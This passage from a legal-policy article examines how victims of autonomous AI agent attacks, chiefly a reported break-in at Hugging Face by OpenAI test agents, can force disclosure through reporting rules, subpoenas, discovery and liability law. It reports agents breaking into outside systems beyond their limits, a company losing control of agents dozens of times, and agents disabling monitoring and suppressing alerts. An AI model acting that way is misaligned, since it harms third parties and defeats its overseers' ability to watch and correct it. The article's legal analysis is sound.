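A confidential report can leave a victim knowing no more than before. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public or to anyone the model harmed. Only staff with "a specific need to know" can see a separate set of reports on internal use of frontier models, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of such information, when the federal government would deal with a serious national security threat. They want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies directly, and they note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to exchange confidential information with other countries under an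 agreement. With such an agreement, the AI Office could tell American officials about an attack on an American company.

Aviation deals with this by treating near misses and accidents differently. In the United States, pilots can report a near miss to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lesson. That confidentiality doesn't cover accidents or crimes. AI incident reporting could work similarly. A confidential report would be enough if agents found a hole in a developer's sandbox and went no further. But if they got into a stranger's server, its owner would have to know, even if that embarrassed the developer.

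The government can also tell the owner without publishing anything. The office that receives a developer's report could ask which outside parties the agents reached and whether each has been notified. Within a day, it could send the names of those that haven't, with the indicators, to their national CERTs. The clinic's CERT would then phone to tell it, in its own language, which password to change. The developer's training methods and transcripts would stay in the confidential file.

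## Forcing disclosure through the courts and legislatures

If a developer refuses to answer the clinic or its national CERT, the clinic needs a law that can force the developer to hand over records. A business that pays for a developer's models can often rely on its contract, which may entitle it to incident notices, copies of its own logs or an audit. The clinic has no contract with the developer or the travel agency. Hugging Face did have a contract with OpenAI, but OpenAI was the customer. Terms of service normally forbid customers to break into the supplier's systems, so Hugging Face might be able to sue over the break-in, but such terms rarely require a customer to share its research records.

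### Preservation demands

A preservation demand is a letter telling a company to keep evidence for a possible lawsuit. Anyone can send one without going to court. In the United States, companies must keep relevant records once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, and receiving a letter makes it hard to claim they didn't expect one. If a company carelessly loses electronic records it had to keep, a federal judge can order steps to make up for the loss. If it destroyed them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company.

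The Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states sent OpenAI such a letter on 3 August, two weeks after Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it. They listed eleven categories of material, including records of how OpenAI discovered the attack, of earlier break-ins by its models, and of staff concerns about safeguards. They did not ask OpenAI to hand over any documents, but they did ask it to stop running tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks.

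The clinic could send a similar letter on the day it learns the developer's name.

### Criminal complaints

Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who had attacked it. The attorneys general identify the agency as the FBI.

Investigators can use search warrants and grand jury subpoenas to get records that a victim can't. They don't usually share these records, and US law keeps most grand jury material secret. In April 2026, Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University (Florida Attorney General's office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

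The Hugging Face attack would be hard to prosecute as hacking. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Public accounts of the case mention no charges.

A victim also has to make legal decisions while the police are still looking for the attacker. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* notes that the duty to notify others and the terms of an insurance policy can depend on whether the attacker was a criminal group, a state or a laboratory running a test. Many cyber insurance policies exclude some attacks by states, and a company in Hugging Face's position on 16 July could not have told its insurer whether such an exclusion applied.

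### Disclosure before and during a lawsuit

Some courts can order a company to disclose documents before anyone has sued it. In England, a judge can order this against a likely defendant. A judge can also issue a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires a third party that got mixed up in a wrong, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. An English clinic could use one to make a cloud provider reveal who had rented the IP address that the agent logged in from.

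California is much stricter. Its rules let people secure evidence before suing, but not if the aim is to find out whether they have a case or whom to sue. The usual workaround is to sue unnamed "Does" and then subpoena companies that can identify them. For victims abroad, US federal courts can also order a company in their district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit, even one the victim is seriously planning but hasn't filed. The clinic could use this route to get records from a developer in San Francisco while suing in its own country, though the judge can refuse.

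Once a US lawsuit is under way, discovery entitles each side to obtain the other's relevant documents, within reason, and to question witnesses under oath. In the Hugging Face case, discovery could cover the transcripts, the message board and the exact prompt. The judge can protect trade secrets by allowing only lawyers and outside experts to read them. Most countries in continental Europe have no equally broad procedure.

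However, the victim first needs a claim that a judge won't dismiss. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over losses of at least $5,000, a threshold Hugging Face must have passed quickly, but proving intent is a problem here too. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but US courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial.

Hugging Face chose not to sue. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue demanded full traces and computing power instead of taking legal action, because he regarded the attack as a problem for the whole field. The company also had practical reasons not to sue. It was already getting some information from OpenAI, and a lawsuit might have ended that cooperation. Discovery would also have let OpenAI's lawyers demand Hugging Face's security records and argue that weak defences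 had contributed to the damage.

The civil time limit under the hacking law is two years, so Hugging Face has until about July 2028 to sue if it changes its mind. A victim can ask the developer for a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit while the two sides share records.

### What officials asked OpenAI for

State officials and members of Congress have pressed OpenAI harder than Hugging Face has, at least in public. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, and 28 other House members sent OpenAI a letter asking it to publish the logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The questions covered the prompt, the scoring rules, the models' reasoning, how often agents had acted outside their limits in the past year, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed.

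OpenAI replied a week late, pointing mainly to material that it and others had already published. Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September that the response was insufficient and that OpenAI had failed to release the logs. He also objected that supervised access for hand-picked investigators was not public release. The most important open question for victims was what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took.

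A letter from members of Congress has no legal force. A House committee can issue a subpoena, but Casar's party was in the minority and controlled no committees. A victim needs a private copy of the parts about its own systems, but Casar's main request was for something else.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, used his subpoena power to send OpenAI 16 requests for documents and answers (*Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026). His office asked the company to identify every account, credential and computer system involved in the attack, and to produce documents showing all the harm anyone suffered. If a document no longer existed, OpenAI had to say who was responsible for destroying it, when and why. Victims could reuse many of these instructions in their own requests.

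Other parts of the subpoena went further than the incident required. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* highlights the eighth request, which sought the identity of everyone who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. The attorneys general had asked OpenAI weeks earlier to protect whistleblowers, but a list of names could discourage staff from speaking up.

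Alabama's subpoena also has a narrow legal basis, a single consumer protection statute. Marshall said he wanted to find out whether OpenAI had broken such laws and put Alabamians at risk, according to the Alabama Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Nothing obliges him to share what he gets with Hugging Face. OpenAI responded publicly that it would share a technical report with the relevant authorities once its review was complete, according to CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

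California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on 30 September as part of a formal investigation into the attack (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued 47 days later. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

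During the investigation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the more than 50 undisclosed incidents may have stayed inside OpenAI's network and had no outside victims. But a company that found odd traces in its logs last summer can't tell whether it was affected by one of these incidents.

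OpenAI disputes the accusation of stonewalling. It says it had notified affected organisations and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also complains that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

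The allegations in a complaint are also unproven. Bonta's office writes, for example, that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's August report, an internal alert came first.

| Date (2026) | Step | Request | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Hugging Face reports the attack to the FBI | A criminal investigation | Nothing known |
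| 3 August | Letter from 15 attorneys general | Keep eleven categories of records and stop some tests | Nothing known |
| 10 August | Letter from 29 members of Congress | Publish the logs and answer 23 questions | A reply on 31 August, without the logs |
| 20 August | Alabama's subpoena | Documents and answers by 14 September | Nothing known |
| 2 September | Casar's second letter | Full answers by 15 September | Nothing known |
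| 30 September | California's subpoena | Information on incidents involving OpenAI's models | Mostly public or redacted material, according to the state |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit | Court orders, penalties, restitution and profits | No ruling known |

"Nothing known" means that no public account mentions a result. OpenAI may have given some of these officials records in confidence.

California's lawsuit could force much more disclosure than its subpoena, because the state can now use discovery and ask a judge to enforce it. The transcripts would probably go to the state's lawyers under a confidentiality order, and Hugging Face would need the court's permission to see them.

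The case is also unlikely to bring Hugging Face much money. Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a company to return money it wrongly obtained but doesn't provide damages for a victim's repair costs. Civil penalties are up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each against both defendants, the penalties could reach $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could make the total far larger.

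A court can't order OpenAI to produce records that don't exist. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

### Lawsuits over chatbot logs

Courts have more experience with chatbot conversations than with agents' transcripts. The largest order so far came in a copyright case that the *New York Times* filed against OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT conversations to see whether the model reproduced its articles. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant and that producing them would invade its users' privacy. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

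Volume would therefore not excuse a developer from producing 1,300 transcripts, though a transcript can be far longer than a conversation. The privacy objection is also weaker for internal tests, which have no users, and the developer can remove other victims' data. But the newspaper waited two years for a final decision on the conversations, and a victim needs most of the records within days.

The plaintiffs in the copyright case were companies with large legal budgets. People harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot are more like the clinic, because the conversations are stored in an account they never held.

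The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son in August 2025, sued OpenAI that December, arguing that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. The estate could quote only the parts of his conversations that he had posted online, and it complained that OpenAI had declined to provide the full chat history.

In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that her former boyfriend used the model to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. She had seen the reports, but the conversations that produced them were in his account. In the *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a request for an urgent court order, her lawyers said they had given OpenAI both people's names. This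 meant OpenAI could identify the account, whereas Hugging Face had no name to give anyone in mid-July.

Doe may have trouble proving that the chatbot caused the harm. Robert Tauler, a lawyer who isn't involved in the case, called the causal link "very attenuated" in the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*. Hugging Face would be able to prove causation more easily, since OpenAI agrees that its agents broke in.

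Relatives who can open a user's account start with far more evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, found his conversations with ChatGPT and quoted them in their lawsuit. OpenAI answered that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides could argue from the same text, whereas in the Adams case only OpenAI could check whether the published extracts were representative.

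Even a formal request for personal data can be slow. The complaint in another lawsuit against OpenAI describes a data access request that took over four months, according to Tech Observer.

### Legal privilege

A developer can refuse to hand over some documents even in discovery. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. A related rule, work-product protection, covers material prepared by lawyers, or by experts they hire, because they expect a lawsuit. The underlying facts aren't privileged. A transcript that OpenAI's systems recorded on 11 July doesn't become privileged just because the company later sent it to a lawyer.

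After a breach, a company's lawyers often hire an outside security firm so that its report counts as legal work, even though the company also needs the report to repair its systems. Federal trial courts have ruled both ways on whether such reports qualify.

| Company that had the breach | Report by | Did it have to hand over the report? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | Verizon | Mostly no | One team worked for the lawyers, and a separate team did the ordinary investigation |
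| Experian (2017) | Mandiant | No | Lawyers hired the firm, and Experian's own response team never got the full report |
| Capital One (2020) | Mandiant | Yes | The bank already had a contract for such work and shared the report widely, including with regulators |
| Clark Hill (2021) | Duff & Phelps | Yes | The law firm had no other full investigation, and it shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI |
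| Rutter's (2021) | Kroll | Yes | The company wanted to know whether a breach had happened at all |

A company is therefore more likely to keep a report secret if it can show that it would not have commissioned the same work unless it expected a lawsuit.

In its August report, OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as both assisting its lawyers and helping to validate findings and improve its technology and procedures. The second description sounds like ordinary business work, so a victim's lawyer would quote it alongside the Capital One ruling. OpenAI could reply that CrowdStrike did separate work for its lawyers, as Verizon did for Target's lawyers.

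OpenAI describes METR and Redwood Research's review separately and doesn't connect it with the company's lawyers, so OpenAI would find it hard to claim privilege over METR's longer private report. It could still ask the court to protect its trade secrets. The federal rulings wouldn't bind the judge in California's lawsuit, because that case is in a state court with its own rules on privilege.

A victim should insist on a privilege log, which lists each document that a company withholds, its author and recipients, and the reason for withholding it. Alabama's subpoena requires one. With the log, the victim can see which documents exist and challenge doubtful claims of privilege.

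A company can also lose its privilege. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI gave a reason for deleting data from a pirate library, then claimed that its reasons were privileged. Wang ruled that it had waived the privilege and ordered it to turn over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion. Bloomberg Law's *In Rare Move, OpenAI Must Share Lawyer Records* (2025) called this extraordinarily rare. OpenAI said it would appeal. A developer that publicly explains why it deleted an agent's records should expect a similar argument.

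### The EU's Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive, applied through each member state's national laws, will make it easier for people to get evidence about defective products, including software and AI systems. If a person claiming compensation presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

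The directive also provides presumptions, which shift part of the burden of proof:

- If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If the case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

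The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

Suppose a developer releases a new agent in 2027, and the agent deletes a private person's family photos from a home server in Spain. The owner could show the court her login records and ask for the agent's transcript. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the agent was defective, but she would still have to prove the loss. If she could restore the photos from a backup for free, she might have no loss to claim.

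Hugging Face could not use these rules because it is a company, and only natural persons can claim compensation for their own losses. The veterinary clinic couldn't either, even if its owner ran it without a company, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. It covers the destruction or corruption of data but not copying, so private users whose data the July agents only copied would also have trouble claiming.

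A second obstacle is that the directive may not cover an unreleased model. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive defines putting into service as a product's first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A developer testing its own model on American computers would have a good argument that it had done neither. The argument would be weaker for a test in an EU data centre, because the test is arguably a commercial activity.

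The rules apply only to products released after 9 December, so they won't cover GPT-5.6 Sol unless a later update changes it substantially.

### Pending bills

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have suited companies better. It would have let them ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system, even before filing a lawsuit. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would not have covered the July attack anyway, because that attack didn't involve a high-risk system.

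In the US Senate, Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. This would help victims reach discovery, but they would still have to file a lawsuit and wait. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act the same month. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a government testing programme before release and to give the Department of Energy information about their models, but it would not give victims a right to see this information. Either bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

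The Hugging Face attack also prompted a bipartisan bill that would give the government an AI kill switch, according to a headline in TechSpot. A kill switch could help a victim whose systems are still under attack by stopping the agent, but it wouldn't reveal what the agent had already taken.

The new state laws on incident reporting have a similar weakness, since they require developers to report to agencies rather than victims. A bill written for victims would require a developer to preserve its records once it had good reason to think its agent had entered someone else's system. The developer would then have to give the system's owner the relevant records within a fixed time, in confidence where necessary. These duties would have to cover incidents during training and testing too.

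Developers could fairly object that competitors might pose as victims to obtain secrets. To prevent this, the law could borrow the EU directive's plausibility test and require victims to produce matching entries from their own logs before getting disclosure. Hugging Face could have met this condition on 20 July with the hostname of OpenAI's package server, and the clinic could meet it with log entries showing one login and one delete command.
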